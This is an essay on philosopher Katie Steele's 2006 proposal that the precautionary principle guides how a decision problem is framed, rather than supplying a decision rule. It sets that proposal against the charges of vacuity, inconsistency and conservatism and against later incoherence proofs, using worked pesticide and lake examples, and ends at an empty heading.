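# Katie Steele on the precautionary principle in public decision-making

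## The precautionary principle and the charges against it before 2006

Katie Steele is a philosopher at the Australian National University (ANU) who works on rational choice, the ethics of risk and climate policy (ANU, *Associate Professor Katie Steele*). A year before she completed her doctorate, Steele (2006) asked in *The precautionary principle* whether the principle is a new approach to public decision-making, and whether it can be defended against critics who call it empty, contradictory or timid.

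The precautionary principle, which has many formulations, holds that lack of scientific certainty should not block action against serious possible harm. It is usually summarized as "better safe than sorry." Much of its appeal comes from cases such as asbestos, where, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, proof of a link to lung disease came too late to prevent severe damage. A forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, was part of German environmental policy in the 1970s, and the United Nations gave the idea its first international recognition in 1982. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar then at the University of Chicago and the principle's most prominent critic, wrote that at least fourteen international documents contained some version of it.

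### Rio and Wingspread

Two wordings dominate the debate. The first is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, a government facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This obliges a government to do very little, since it may still decline to act because the measure costs too much or because the damage would be slight.

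The second wording came from a meeting that the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) held in January 1998 for 32 scientists, lawyers, scholars and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Under their statement, which appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), precautionary measures "should be taken" whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the measures need not be cost-effective.

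The Wingspread statement also places the burden of proof, the duty to produce evidence of safety or harm, on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public. Principle 15 does not assign this burden. The Wingspread participants complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove the damage afterwards. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proponent must show safety up to some threshold, and the hard question is where to set it. The encyclopedia treats as a misconception the view, sometimes held by critics, that a company must prove absolute safety, which no company could do. The placement of the burden matters because a firm that must show safety has a reason to study its product, while a firm whose product is presumed safe until someone proves otherwise may prefer not to.

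Finally, the Wingspread statement calls for an open and democratic process and for an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action". Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration calls for neither. Separate principles in the Declaration cover public participation and environmental impact assessment, but they do not call for comparing a proposal with its alternatives.

Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, thought the common labels of "weak" for Rio and "strong" for Wingspread were misleading, since the two differ in kind more than in degree. Rio is "argumentative" because it restricts the arguments that people may use in a debate, whereas Wingspread is "prescriptive" because it is a rule about what to do.

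### Decision problems and decision rules

Most of the charges rest on a few ideas from decision theory, which can be illustrated with a case that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised in 1997. A lake seems to be dying and nobody fully understands why. Officials can choose between two acts, adding iron acetate to the water or doing nothing. Scientists hold three opinions, which serve as the possible states of the world: the iron will save the lake, the lake will recover unaided, or it will die whatever anyone does. Each act has an outcome in each state, and each outcome has a value, or utility. Hansson gives the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm that iron does to animals drinking there a value of −5. Adding iron therefore yields −5, −5 and −17 in the three states, and doing nothing yields −12, 0 and −12.

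Those acts, states, outcomes and values, together with any available probabilities, make up a decision problem. A decision rule specifies which act or acts one may choose in a given decision problem.

The standard rule is to maximise expected utility, which is the average value of an act's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Adding iron to the lake is better than doing nothing by 7 if the first opinion is right, and worse by 5 if either of the others is. If p is the probability that the first opinion is right, adding iron has the higher expected utility when 7p > 5(1 − p), or p > 5/12.

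But officials may have no defensible value for p. Decision theorists speak of *risk* when the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, of *uncertainty* (also called deep uncertainty) when she knows the outcomes but has no precise probabilities, and of *ignorance* when even her list of outcomes is incomplete. Expected utility requires probabilities, so without further assumptions it works only under risk. Maximin, the rule of picking the act whose worst outcome is least bad, requires only a ranking of outcomes, so it is an obvious candidate for a precautionary decision rule under uncertainty. It doesn't help under ignorance, because the decision-maker can't rank outcomes she hasn't thought of.

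Maximin has an awkward side, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy brings out with a small example.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Act B | 15 | 5 | 5 |

A follower of maximin must choose A, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Even if she learns that Scenario 1 has a probability of 0.99, so that the expected utility of A is 6.99 and that of B is 14.9, maximin still favours A because it does not use probabilities. B has the higher expected utility whenever the probability of Scenario 1 is above one in nine. The choice of A looks absurd only if the numbers measure how much better one outcome is than another, and only if there is no disastrous threshold between 6 and 5. If 5 meant the collapse of a fishery and 6 its survival, A would look much more sensible.

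The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defended maximin as the core of the principle in 2006, accepted this and limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions. Probabilities must be unavailable or very insecure. The decision-makers must care little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The rejected acts must have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats must be realistic.

### Vacuous, inconsistent, too conservative

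Steele names three charges against the precautionary principle: that it is vacuous, inconsistent, and based on an excessively conservative attitude to risk.

The table above shows one version of the third charge. Sandin and colleagues describe another, which they call absolutism. Suppose a food colouring carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10<sup>19</sup> over a seventy-year life. Cancer is a serious harm, and food without the colouring is nearly as appetising, so a believer in precaution would apparently have to ban it, although the ban would barely change anyone's chance of getting cancer. Sandin and colleagues reply that the principle allows action without *full* certainty, which is very different from action without evidence. A regulator can require a stated level of evidence before precaution applies, or ignore probabilities below some cut-off.

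Conservatism about risk is not a fault in itself. Sunstein points out that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a one per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average ($19.80). That is why people buy insurance. Expected utility theory can accommodate some of this caution by giving very large losses more than proportionate weight. The charge therefore has much more force against caution that persists however small the probability of harm than against caution in general.

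One form of the charge of vacuity is that the principle has too many meanings. In the dying lake example, two precautionary rules lead to opposite acts. Hansson holds that precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he would leave the lake alone, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12 and that of adding iron is −17. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke favour minimax regret, which compares each act with the best available act in each state and picks the one with the smallest maximum shortfall. Adding iron can fall short by 5 at most and doing nothing by 7, so under their rule one should add the iron. Sandin and colleagues admit that the principle is poorly defined, and more so than rivals backed by a body of court cases and official guidance. They think this can be fixed if whoever invokes the principle specifies the type of hazard, the level of evidence, the kind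 of measure and how binding the measure is.

The other charge is that the clear versions of the principle are too obvious to be worth stating. Sunstein calls the weak versions a truism. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) says much the same of the Rio version, since no reasonable decision rule would require full certainty before recommending cost-effective measures against serious damage. This seems true of reasonable decision rules, but less true of how people reason. Sunstein cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps on global warming until they are sure it is a problem, and he grants that scientific doubt held back the public health campaign against tobacco. A truism that people regularly ignore can still be worth writing into a treaty, though it does not determine which measure to take.

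### Sunstein's paralysis charge

The most damaging charge against the precautionary principle was that it is inconsistent. Sunstein made this charge famous without mathematics before Martin Peterson gave it a formal proof in 2006.

He targets the strong version of the principle, which he takes to demand regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He adds only that the risk must have some minimal scientific plausibility. This version seems to require strict controls on nuclear power, genetically modified food and arsenic in drinking water.

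The controls themselves can do harm, first by depriving people of benefits. Slow, careful testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps them from getting good ones, and a ban on genetically modified crops might lead to deaths in poor countries that cheaper, healthier food would have prevented. Controls can also replace one hazard with another. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal, and if a water company cannot afford to remove arsenic, its customers may go back to private wells that contain more of it.

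The third way is through cost alone. Richer people tend to be healthier, so a rule that makes a society poorer may shorten some lives. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein 2002), a shorter version of the argument, reports estimates that one death follows from every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory spending. The proposed arsenic standard would have cost about $200 million a year, which on those figures implies 4 to 29 deaths. Estimates of the lives it would save ranged from about five to a little over a hundred. Sunstein concedes that researchers dispute the link between spending and deaths, and he does not commit himself to any of these numbers. His argument does not depend on them, because the strong version of the principle requires only speculative evidence.

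If any plausible risk is enough to forbid an activity, and regulation also carries plausible risks, then the principle forbids regulation. It also forbids doing nothing, and every half-measure in between. Sunstein's complaint is therefore that the principle gives no direction, not that it gives bad direction. He argues that people find it helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They notice the losses from a new technology more than the benefits they would forgo without it, and they pay attention to vivid hazards while neglecting dull ones.

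This charge and the charge of vacuity together form what Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science and a different person from Katie Steele, calls the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). The principle is true but trivial if read weakly, and if read strongly it forbids the very precautions it recommends. Gardiner's restricted maximin avoids the second problem, but Daniel Steel thinks it probably has the first, because hardly anyone disputes a precaution that is sure to prevent catastrophe at almost no cost.

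Defenders' standard reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the economist Alan Randall, is that Sunstein has refuted a principle few people hold. They say his argument depends on two unstated assumptions: that any risk triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. But most versions apply only to severe threats, and historical case studies suggest that these risks are seldom equal.

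This has some merit, but it fits Rio better than Wingspread, which does not require the harm to be serious. Nor does a threshold of seriousness or evidence remove the difficulty. Daniel Steel observes that, with evidence thresholds, the contradiction returns whenever the precaution's side effects are well enough supported to pass the test. Nuclear accidents and climate change, for example, are both serious and scientifically credible.

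He also rejects two other defences of the principle. The first is that precaution always concerns a particular danger, so a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to guard against infection may ignore the risk of drug-resistant bacteria. But there is no good reason to ignore a plausible and significant harm, and Sunstein objects to exactly this habit. The second defence is that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to do good. But a regulation is something a government does, so the duty not to cause harm also covers the harms that follow from it.

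The remaining claim, that the risks on the two sides are rarely equal, is probably true. It breaks the deadlock, but only for someone who has already identified and compared the risks of acting and of not acting. Sunstein does not object to this comparison, which he calls sensible balancing, but he thinks that a principle amended in this way has lost most of what made it distinctive. Randall's reply does not settle which alternatives to compare, or which of their possible effects to consider. The Wingspread statement at least calls for examining the full range of alternatives, in a sentence that Sunstein omits when he quotes it. Steele thinks the principle's role is at this stage, before anyone applies a decision rule.

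## Steele's 2006 proposal: precaution as guidance on setting up a decision

Steele argues that the precautionary principle is valuable because it emphasises aspects of good decision-making that fall outside formal decision theory and that people often neglect in practice. On her reading, it offers guidelines for formulating a decision problem and does not change the standard decision rules. Those rules apply only to a problem that someone has already formulated. An official can correctly maximise expected utility and still choose badly if the formulation omits the best available act or the worst possible outcome.

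Under the guidelines, decision-makers should compare an act with the feasible alternatives and properly represent all its potential outcomes, including those that are merely probable or scientifically uncertain. They also have to settle how good or bad each outcome is and who must prove what. Steele thinks the principle appeals to the ethical ideals of sustainable development on both questions. Her paper appeared in a law journal, and in 2010 she wrote a chapter on the principle for a handbook on political and civic leadership.

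### Acts and outcomes

An invented example shows how much the way a decision is set up can matter. An agency must decide whether to approve a new pesticide. Approval has a utility of 10, because it leads to larger harvests, and a ban has a utility of 0. The agency maximises expected utility, as it will in every variation below, so it approves the pesticide.

But a few laboratory results suggest that the pesticide could wipe out the region's wild pollinators, and the agency left this possibility out because nobody had established the link. Suppose it now gives this outcome a probability of 5 per cent and a value of −300. The expected utility of approval drops to 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−300) = −5.5, and a ban becomes the better choice. Then someone points out that the agency could approve a safe substitute, which works slightly less well but is worth 7, more than either approving the original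 pesticide or banning it.

| | Pesticide harmless (95%) | Pesticide harmful (5%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the pesticide | 10 | −300 | −5.5 |
| Ban it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve the substitute | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The agency applied the same rule each time and reached three different decisions.

Other writers who treat precaution as procedure also stress alternatives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a six-step "precautionary assessment" that Joel Tickner proposed in 2001. Officials define the problem, identify the people involved, allocate responsibility, study the effects on health and the environment, assess the alternatives, and only then choose a measure. Tickner wanted regulators to shift their attention from the hazards of a few options to the search for better ones. No general rule sets how long that search should last, and a firm that applies for approval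 of one product has little reason to mention its competitors' products.

The neglect of uncertain outcomes is easier to explain. According to the encyclopedia, critics of ordinary risk management find that officials tend to dismiss low probabilities as unrealistic, give present costs more weight than later benefits, and overlook the social and psychological after-effects of a disaster. Sven Ove Hansson added the "tuxedo fallacy", which is treating a decision as if its probabilities were as well known as those in a casino.

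Using a probability of 5 per cent in the example may commit this fallacy. If the evidence supports only a range from 1 to 10 per cent, the expected utility of approving the pesticide lies anywhere between 6.9 and −21, and the agency cannot tell whether a ban is better than approval. The substitute is still better than approval, because its utility of 7 exceeds every possible value for approval. Considering more acts can therefore sometimes let an agency decide without a precise probability.

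Where it does not, the agency needs a rule for choosing under deep uncertainty, which guidance on setting up the problem doesn't provide. Steele later worked on this question separately. *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014), a joint paper listed among her publications in the PhilPeople directory, argues that a rational person's probabilities need not be precise, and that someone with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions.

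### Values and the burden of proof

The value of −300 is a moral judgement as well as a scientific one. If the agency valued the loss of the pollinators at −100, approval would have an expected utility of 4.5, which is better than a ban but still worse than the substitute. At a probability of 5 per cent, a ban is better than approval only if the harm is worse than −190, while the substitute is better than approval whenever the harm is worse than −50. Two officials who valued the loss at −100 and −300 would therefore disagree about whether to ban the pesticide or approve it, but both would choose the substitute if it were an option.

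Steele wants ideals of sustainable development to guide such values. The encyclopedia cites her paper among several that link precaution to these ideals. According to the encyclopedia, it is difficult to justify the principle this way because the concept of sustainability is vague and contested. It adds that writers on sustainability often use the precautionary principle to turn their own concept into something a policymaker can apply. If each idea gets its content from the other, neither helps an official choose between −100 and −300.

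The ideals still give some guidance. They include leaving future generations an intact environment and not destroying important resources for short-term gain. An agency that follows them would count the losses of people not yet born, and would probably treat a permanent loss as worse than a repairable one. The ideals indicate in which direction to adjust a value, but not by how much. The encyclopedia suggests that human rights and justice between generations might justify special care for the environment without any mention of sustainability. Steele could then avoid that vague term, but the agency still wouldn't know how much to adjust each value.

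Some moral ideals may also not fit into a table of utilities. In *Modelling the Moral Dimension of Decisions*, Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) asked whether decision theory is biased towards consequentialism, the family of views on which the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. They argued that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of rival theories, but that other versions fit less easily, so it is not necessarily neutral between moral theories. The agency can easily express a strong preference for preserving species by giving extinction a large negative utility, but an absolute duty never to risk an extinction is harder to express. If the agency gives extinction a utility of minus infinity, any act with the slightest chance of causing one also has an expected utility of minus infinity. When every act carries some such chance, the agency can't rank them, which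 leads to the paralysis that Sunstein described.

Permanent losses deserve extra weight, apart from any ethical reason, because they can prevent a decision-maker from using what she later learns. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an act that keeps options open has additional value when she may learn more later. The encyclopedia's example is a rainforest, which people could use in many ways until somebody clears it. In the pesticide case, suppose a conclusive field trial and the delay it causes lower the value of the outcome by 1. The agency could run the trial, then approve the pesticide if it is harmless and the substitute if it is not. This plan is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 7 − 1 = 8.85, which is more than any act in the table.

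The trial raises the questions of who should pay for it and what the agency should assume in the meantime. Part of the answer follows from the values. Approving a harmful pesticide is 300 worse than banning it, and banning a harmless one is 10 worse than approving it. The agency should therefore approve only if the pesticide is at least thirty times as likely to be harmless as harmful, so the probability of harm can be at most 1 in 31, or about 3.2 per cent. If the substitute is available, the limit falls to just under 1 per cent. A firm whose product starts at a 5 per cent probability of harm therefore needs stronger evidence of safety when a good alternative exists.

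This calculation cannot determine the starting figure when nobody has tested the product. An agency that leaves unproven harms out of its table in effect starts at zero and places the burden on the public. Some regulators already do the opposite. Toxicologists who set exposure limits for people take the level that seems acceptable in animal tests and divide it, usually by 100, to allow for what they don't know about the differences between animals and humans. They can revise that margin as evidence comes in. Scientists ordinarily guard more against asserting a link that does not exist than against missing one that does, but the philosopher Stephen John has defended a different balance for regulators, because their aim is to avoid harm. These approaches fit Steele's proposal well and don't require a new decision rule.

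### How the proposal meets the three charges

The charge of inconsistency is the easiest to answer on Steele's reading. The harms of regulation go into the same table as the harms of the product. If a ban would send farmers back to an older, more toxic pesticide, the agency might value the ban at −8. Approving the new pesticide, at −5.5, would then be the better option if there were no substitute. Expected utility ranks any finite list of acts with finite values, so at least one act is always permissible.

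This reply works because the principle no longer determines which act to choose, which is a large concession. This version of the principle fits the Rio wording and the Wingspread passages on alternatives and the burden of proof, but not the Wingspread demand for precautionary measures. Steele's proposal is better as advice on what to keep from the principle than as an account of everything its supporters have meant by it.

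The charge of excessive conservatism is no more convincing. An agency that follows her guidelines would approve the pesticide if the harm were worth −100 and no substitute existed, and the food colouring's tiny cancer risk would barely change the agency's figures. Caution can still affect the values and the burden of proof, but a critic who thinks that −300 is too pessimistic or that the firm has to prove too much then has a particular number to dispute.

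Some defenders of precaution would make the opposite complaint, that Steele concedes too much. Under maximin, an agency without a substitute would ban the pesticide even at −100, since the worst outcome of a ban is 0. Someone who thinks deep uncertainty about a catastrophe calls for a different decision rule would not accept careful preparation for using the ordinary rule instead.

The hardest objection for Steele to answer is that her guidelines are vacuous. They have some content, because an agency can violate them, for example by considering only approval and a ban, or by leaving out a suspected harm until someone proves it. But they may only restate what good decision-making already requires. Greg Bognar and Martin Peterson have both argued that precautionary decision rules add nothing to established ones. Steele can agree with them, since she doesn't propose a decision rule. Christian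 Munthe's version of the objection applies more directly to her proposal. He started from the precautionary principle and concluded that society needs a policy with a proper degree of precaution and can do without the principle.

Steele has already partly granted this by calling the guidelines aspects of good decision-making, so she has to defend them by saying that people neglect them. The encyclopedia has a similar defence of precaution in general, which is that ordinary risk management allows it but does not require it, and in practice tends to omit it. The best evidence comes from Daniel Steel's review of past cases. He found that delays in responding to early warnings had repeatedly led to serious and lasting harm. Many supposed cases of excessive precaution turned out to involve no regulation, and most of the others involved mild and easily reversible measures, such as a warning label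 on American products containing saccharin. He argues that if officials keep making one type of serious error, they should look for a way to correct it.

This is a reasonable case for having the principle, but it doesn't show that Steele's guidelines are the right corrective. Daniel Steel attributes the pattern partly to politics, because delay is more likely when an influential party stands to gain now and the harm is uncertain or far away. An agency under such pressure can set up its decision table correctly and still delay.

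Another difficulty is that only part of Steele's proposal is distinctively precautionary. The advice to compare alternatives and include all potential outcomes is neutral, since it applies as much to an agency that overlooks the lives a new drug might save as to one that overlooks the drug's side effects. This advice is uncontroversial, but it is also the part of the proposal most open to the charge of redundancy. The proposal favours precaution through its treatment of values and burdens of proof, which relies on the contested ideal of sustainable development.

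Guidance of this kind also gives lawmakers little to write into law. Jonathan Birch has proposed extending the precautionary principle to questions of animal sentience. In a commentary on that proposal, Klein treated the principle as a norm about other norms and warned that the resulting laws would probably be less fine-grained than one would hope. Per Sandin similarly worries that a procedural principle will mix with so many other legal, moral and rational requirements that nobody can recognise it. Both points suggest that a legislature that adopted the guidelines would still have most of its work to do, though neither shows that the guidelines are wrong.

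### A cut-off for remote possibilities

The demand to represent *all* potential outcomes needs a limit. Someone could claim that the pesticide has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a global ecological collapse, worth −20 million. That lowers the expected utility of approval by about 20, more than the whole benefit of the pesticide. The manufacturer could reply with an equally remote possibility that the ban would cause a world famine. Calculating expected utility would still produce an answer, but the answer would depend on who imagined the worse catastrophe.

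Peterson's 2003 suggestion for altering the decision problem makes this worse. Under it, decision-makers should remove from their list any act with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed level. If the level were −200, the agency would have to remove the pesticide, whose harm is valued at −300, even if the chance of harm were one in a billion. If every act carried some remote chance of an outcome that bad, the list would be empty.

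Suppose the agency adopts the cut-off that Sandin and colleagues allow, and ignores probabilities below one in a million. The size of a probability depends on how finely one describes the outcome. Anyone can divide the 5 per cent chance of losing the pollinators into 100,000 equally likely variants, by date and place, each with a probability of one in two million. The agency would then ignore the whole danger. To avoid this, it would have to group similar outcomes before applying the cut-off.

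A cut-off based on evidence avoids this. David Resnik, who defends a principle of reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, counts a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent, an analogy with known cases or a hypothesis that explains the data well. A threat can be plausible in this sense and still be very unlikely. The agency would list the loss of pollinators because of the laboratory results, and would leave out a collapse that somebody had merely imagined. It should apply this test before it considers how bad the outcome would be, because otherwise it could list a threat without any evidence if the outcome were terrible enough.

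Steele's guideline on burdens of proof could serve this purpose. Alessandra Arcuri has proposed dividing the burden, so that those who want regulation must provide some evidence that serious or irreversible harm might occur, and those who want approval must then provide information about the product. In the pesticide case, the laboratory results would meet the opponents' burden, and the firm would then have to provide the field trial. People must still judge how much evidence to require from the opponents, and no threshold helps with an outcome that nobody has thought of.

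### Daniel Steel's alternative

Daniel Steel keeps a procedural requirement but adds to it. His 2014 book, which Steele (2016) reviewed for the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, combines three elements. The first is a "meta-precautionary principle", under which a government that faces a grave danger to the environment may not cite uncertainty as grounds for doing nothing. This principle requires a government to avoid any decision rule that scientific uncertainty could paralyse, but it doesn't determine whether the government should limit arsenic in drinking water to 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion.

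The "tripod" is a decision rule made up of a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. One possible version is that if there is some scientific evidence that an activity will lead to irreversible harm, people should replace it with an alternative where feasible. The final element, proportionality, has two parts. Under *consistency*, a version of the principle cannot justify a precaution that it would also forbid. Under *efficiency*, the cheaper of two consistent precautions is preferable. To find a suitable version, a decision-maker sets a safety target, defines harm as missing that target, and chooses the least demanding knowledge condition that doesn't lead to inconsistency.

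For the pesticide, this gives much the same result as Steele's approach. The laboratory results satisfy the knowledge condition, and the agency turns to the substitute without having to quantify the probability. The two accounts give different results when there is no substitute and the harm is worth −100. Approval then has the higher expected utility. A stricter version of Daniel Steel's principle, on which the mere possibility of irreversible harm justifies a ban, would rule out approval, provided the ban did not also threaten irreversible harm.

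They also disagree about the standard rules. Cost-benefit analysis, as he describes it, supports a precaution only when someone can show that its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Relying on it alone therefore violates the meta-precautionary principle wherever nobody can supply the probabilities. Steele would have the agency describe the uncertainty properly and then apply a standard rule. His account has the advantage under deep uncertainty, where hers provides no rule of its own.

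A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that harm conditions rely on fuzzy terms such as "catastrophe". Daniel Steel calls climate change potentially catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. He denies that a carbon tax would be an economic catastrophe, because it would reduce world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050. The reviewer sees no clear basis for comparing health catastrophes with economic ones. Katie Steele's method requires that comparison because decision-makers must put both on one scale, but it may demand more precision than anyone can defend.

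The reviewer also objects that Daniel Steel counts the same harm two or three times. Scientists following precautionary standards would be more likely to find a genetically modified crop harmful. Regulators instructed to favour precaution would then assess the scientists' report, using a version of the principle they had chosen for that crop.

Steele's proposal has a milder form of this problem, since her values and her burdens of proof draw on the same ideals. Suppose scientists estimate that the pesticide has a 3 per cent chance of doing harm worth −300. If there is no substitute, approval is worth 0.7 and the agency should allow the pesticide. If the scientists double their estimate to 6 per cent as a precaution, the value of approval falls to −8.6 and the agency should ban it. But the −300 already reflected how much worse it is to approve a harmful pesticide than to ban a harmless one,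 so the same concern has been counted twice. An agency can avoid this by putting its moral concern into the values and asking scientists for their honest best estimate and the range of uncertainty around it.

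## Do the proofs of incoherence, from 2006 to 2024, touch Steele's reading?

Martin Peterson published *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* in 2006, the same year as Steele's paper. He treated the principle as a decision rule and proved that it conflicts with other conditions that a rational decision-maker would seem to accept. This differs from Sunstein's charge that precaution forbids every option. Boyer-Kassem points out in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) that Peterson's versions of the principle are consistent on their own and conflict only with the added conditions, so the strength of Peterson's objection depends largely on whether those conditions are reasonable.

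### Swapping two catastrophes

Peterson calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough for precaution to apply, and he allows the boundary to be vague. Under his first version of the principle, one act is better than another if it is less likely to have a fatal outcome, and the two are equally good if they are equally likely to have one.

This version violates the condition of covariance, the idea that, other things being equal, an act is better the less likely its bad outcomes are. Suppose one of an act's outcomes is worse than another but more likely. If the two outcomes swap probabilities and nothing else changes, covariance requires the new act to be better. The following acts show the conflict, with both death tolls counted as catastrophic.

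| | A million deaths | A thousand deaths | No deaths | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original act | 20% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| Act after the swap | 10% | 20% | 70% | 30% |

The chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent either way, so the two acts are equally good under the principle. Under covariance the second act is better, and it reduces the expected number of deaths from 200,100 to 100,200. These two rankings are inconsistent, so nobody can hold both.

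Peterson's proof also assumed that a decision-maker can rank all acts, but Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the contradiction arises without that assumption. Stewart concedes in a footnote that a supporter of precaution might reject the clause about equally risky acts and use some other consideration to choose between them.

A supporter of the principle should reject the clause requiring indifference between a thousand deaths and a million, since nothing in the Rio or Wingspread wording calls for it. Without that clause, the conflict disappears. Shifting probability from one catastrophic outcome to another leaves the total chance of catastrophe unchanged, so the remaining clause doesn't apply. Shifting probability from a catastrophic outcome to a harmless one is an improvement under both conditions. This proof therefore refutes little more than a careless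 wording of the principle.

### Trading catastrophe against benefits

Peterson's second version is harder to avoid. It favours the act that is less likely to be fatal only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is so unlikely that it can be ignored, and the difference in likelihood is large enough. He thought no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject it.

It conflicts with what Boyer-Kassem calls the Archimedean condition, under which some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome can exactly offset a loss among ordinary outcomes. He illustrates this with an act that has four equally likely results, worth +10, +5, −5 and −10, where −10 can stand for the fatal outcome. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 lowers the act's average value by 0.5, and moving ten points from −10 to −5 raises it by 0.5, which offsets the loss.

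Peterson also had to assume that the ranking of acts is complete and transitive, and that it satisfies dominance, under which an act that does at least as well as another in every state is not worse. Stefánsson later proved a stronger result without dominance. He also replaced exact offsetting with the weaker assumption that some extra benefit can *at least* make up for some extra risk of catastrophe.

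His proof uses many small steps. Suppose a difference of five percentage points is large enough to trigger the principle, and a government is comparing six policies. The safest has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the next 11 per cent, and so on up to 15 per cent. Each policy after the first brings enough extra benefit to make up for its additional point of risk, so it is at least as good as the one before. If the ranking is transitive, the policy at 15 per cent is at least as good as the one at 10 per cent, but under the principle it is worse.

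A supporter could use a fixed ceiling on risk instead of a difference. Stefánsson shows that this avoids the intransitivity, but that a regulator could then not safely consider applications one at a time. With a ceiling of 5 per cent, she might approve two chemicals separately, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. Together they carry a risk of almost 6 per cent, so she would have to reject the pair, even if the chemicals do not interact.

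The remaining way to avoid the proof's conclusion is to deny that benefits can ever make up for a greater risk of catastrophe. Stefánsson finds this too implausible to discuss seriously. He notes that most people accept research on artificial intelligence, despite warnings of catastrophe, because they expect it to reduce traffic deaths and improve medical diagnoses.

### Boyer-Kassem's objections

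Boyer-Kassem's first objection is that Peterson's conditions compare the outcomes of acts, and so seem to assume that somebody can list those outcomes. Some writers think precaution matters most when nobody can list them, as when chlorofluorocarbons turned out to destroy the ozone layer. In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), Peterson maintained that he could answer every objection. He replied to this one that the theorem assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows. It requires only that outcomes could be ranked by likelihood and desirability, perhaps after she learned more.

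That saves the theorem but does little to help an official who has to decide before she learns more. Her ignorance doesn't give her a precautionary decision rule either. According to Stefánsson, nobody has yet formulated a plausible and precise rule, cautious or otherwise, for people who know their list of outcomes is incomplete.

The second objection is about values. Boyer-Kassem argues that calling an outcome fatal means holding that even large ordinary benefits cannot compensate for it, while the Archimedean condition assumes that they can. Anyone who accepts the principle therefore has a reason to reject the condition. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), he reports that Peterson admitted the two ideas conflict. He concludes that the theorem shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis, and that choosing between them is a matter of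 values, not rationality.

He is right that a person who consistently refuses such trade-offs does not contradict herself. But her refusal exposes her to the charge of absolutism, which many defenders of precaution accept some trade-offs to avoid.

Boyer-Kassem's third objection is that only the most likely fatal outcome of each act matters in Peterson's second version. His example is a leaking nuclear plant. The numbers below are mine and only illustrative.

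In one example, a repair plan kills the team in a single scenario, which has a probability of 10 per cent. Another plan kills the team in any of five scenarios, each with a probability of about 4 per cent. Comparing the probabilities of individual scenarios favours the second plan, although its total probability of killing the team is about 20 per cent, twice that of the first.

Stefánsson replies that scenarios with identical results should count as one, which gives the right answer of 20 per cent against 10. He admits that the difficulty returns when an act has several different fatal outcomes, and he restricts the principle to cases with only one. He adds that Leonard Savage's standard version of decision theory can give different recommendations when people divide the possible states differently. If so, somebody must divide them sensibly before applying any rule, and Steele's guidelines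 address that stage of a decision.

### Stewart's generalisation

Peterson suggested extending his theorem to outcomes that cannot be compared, and Boyer-Kassem doubted that this was possible. Stewart extended it by replacing the ranking of acts with a choice function, which selects the acceptable acts from a menu. Two acts may both be acceptable because they are equally good, or because there is no fact about which is better. Suppose act X is best by one reasonable standard and worst by another, act Z is the reverse, and act Y comes second on both. A choice function can accept X and Z and reject Y without ranking X against Z.

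Stewart also drops precise probabilities. He allows a set of probability functions, and one event counts as at least as likely as another only if every function in the set gives the first at least as high a probability as the second. Some pairs of events therefore cannot be ranked by likelihood.

Stewart's replacement for the Archimedean condition is very weak. It requires only that, in at least one pair of acts, the act sufficiently more likely to bring catastrophe is still acceptable. The two acts must have the same possible outcomes, exactly one of which is catastrophic and none of which is negligibly unlikely. Because the condition doesn't involve exact offsetting, it answers Daniel Steel's objection that people with only rough categories, such as "good" and "excellent", cannot say which changes offset each other exactly.

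The proof is only a few lines long. The precautionary condition forbids choosing the riskier act in any such pair, and the other condition permits it in at least one. The contradiction holds however uncertain the probabilities or incomparable the values, but Stewart achieves this generality by making the second condition little more than a denial of the first. Most people would probably agree that it is sometimes morally acceptable to run a substantially greater risk of catastrophe for the sake of something else, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

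### A separate scale for catastrophe

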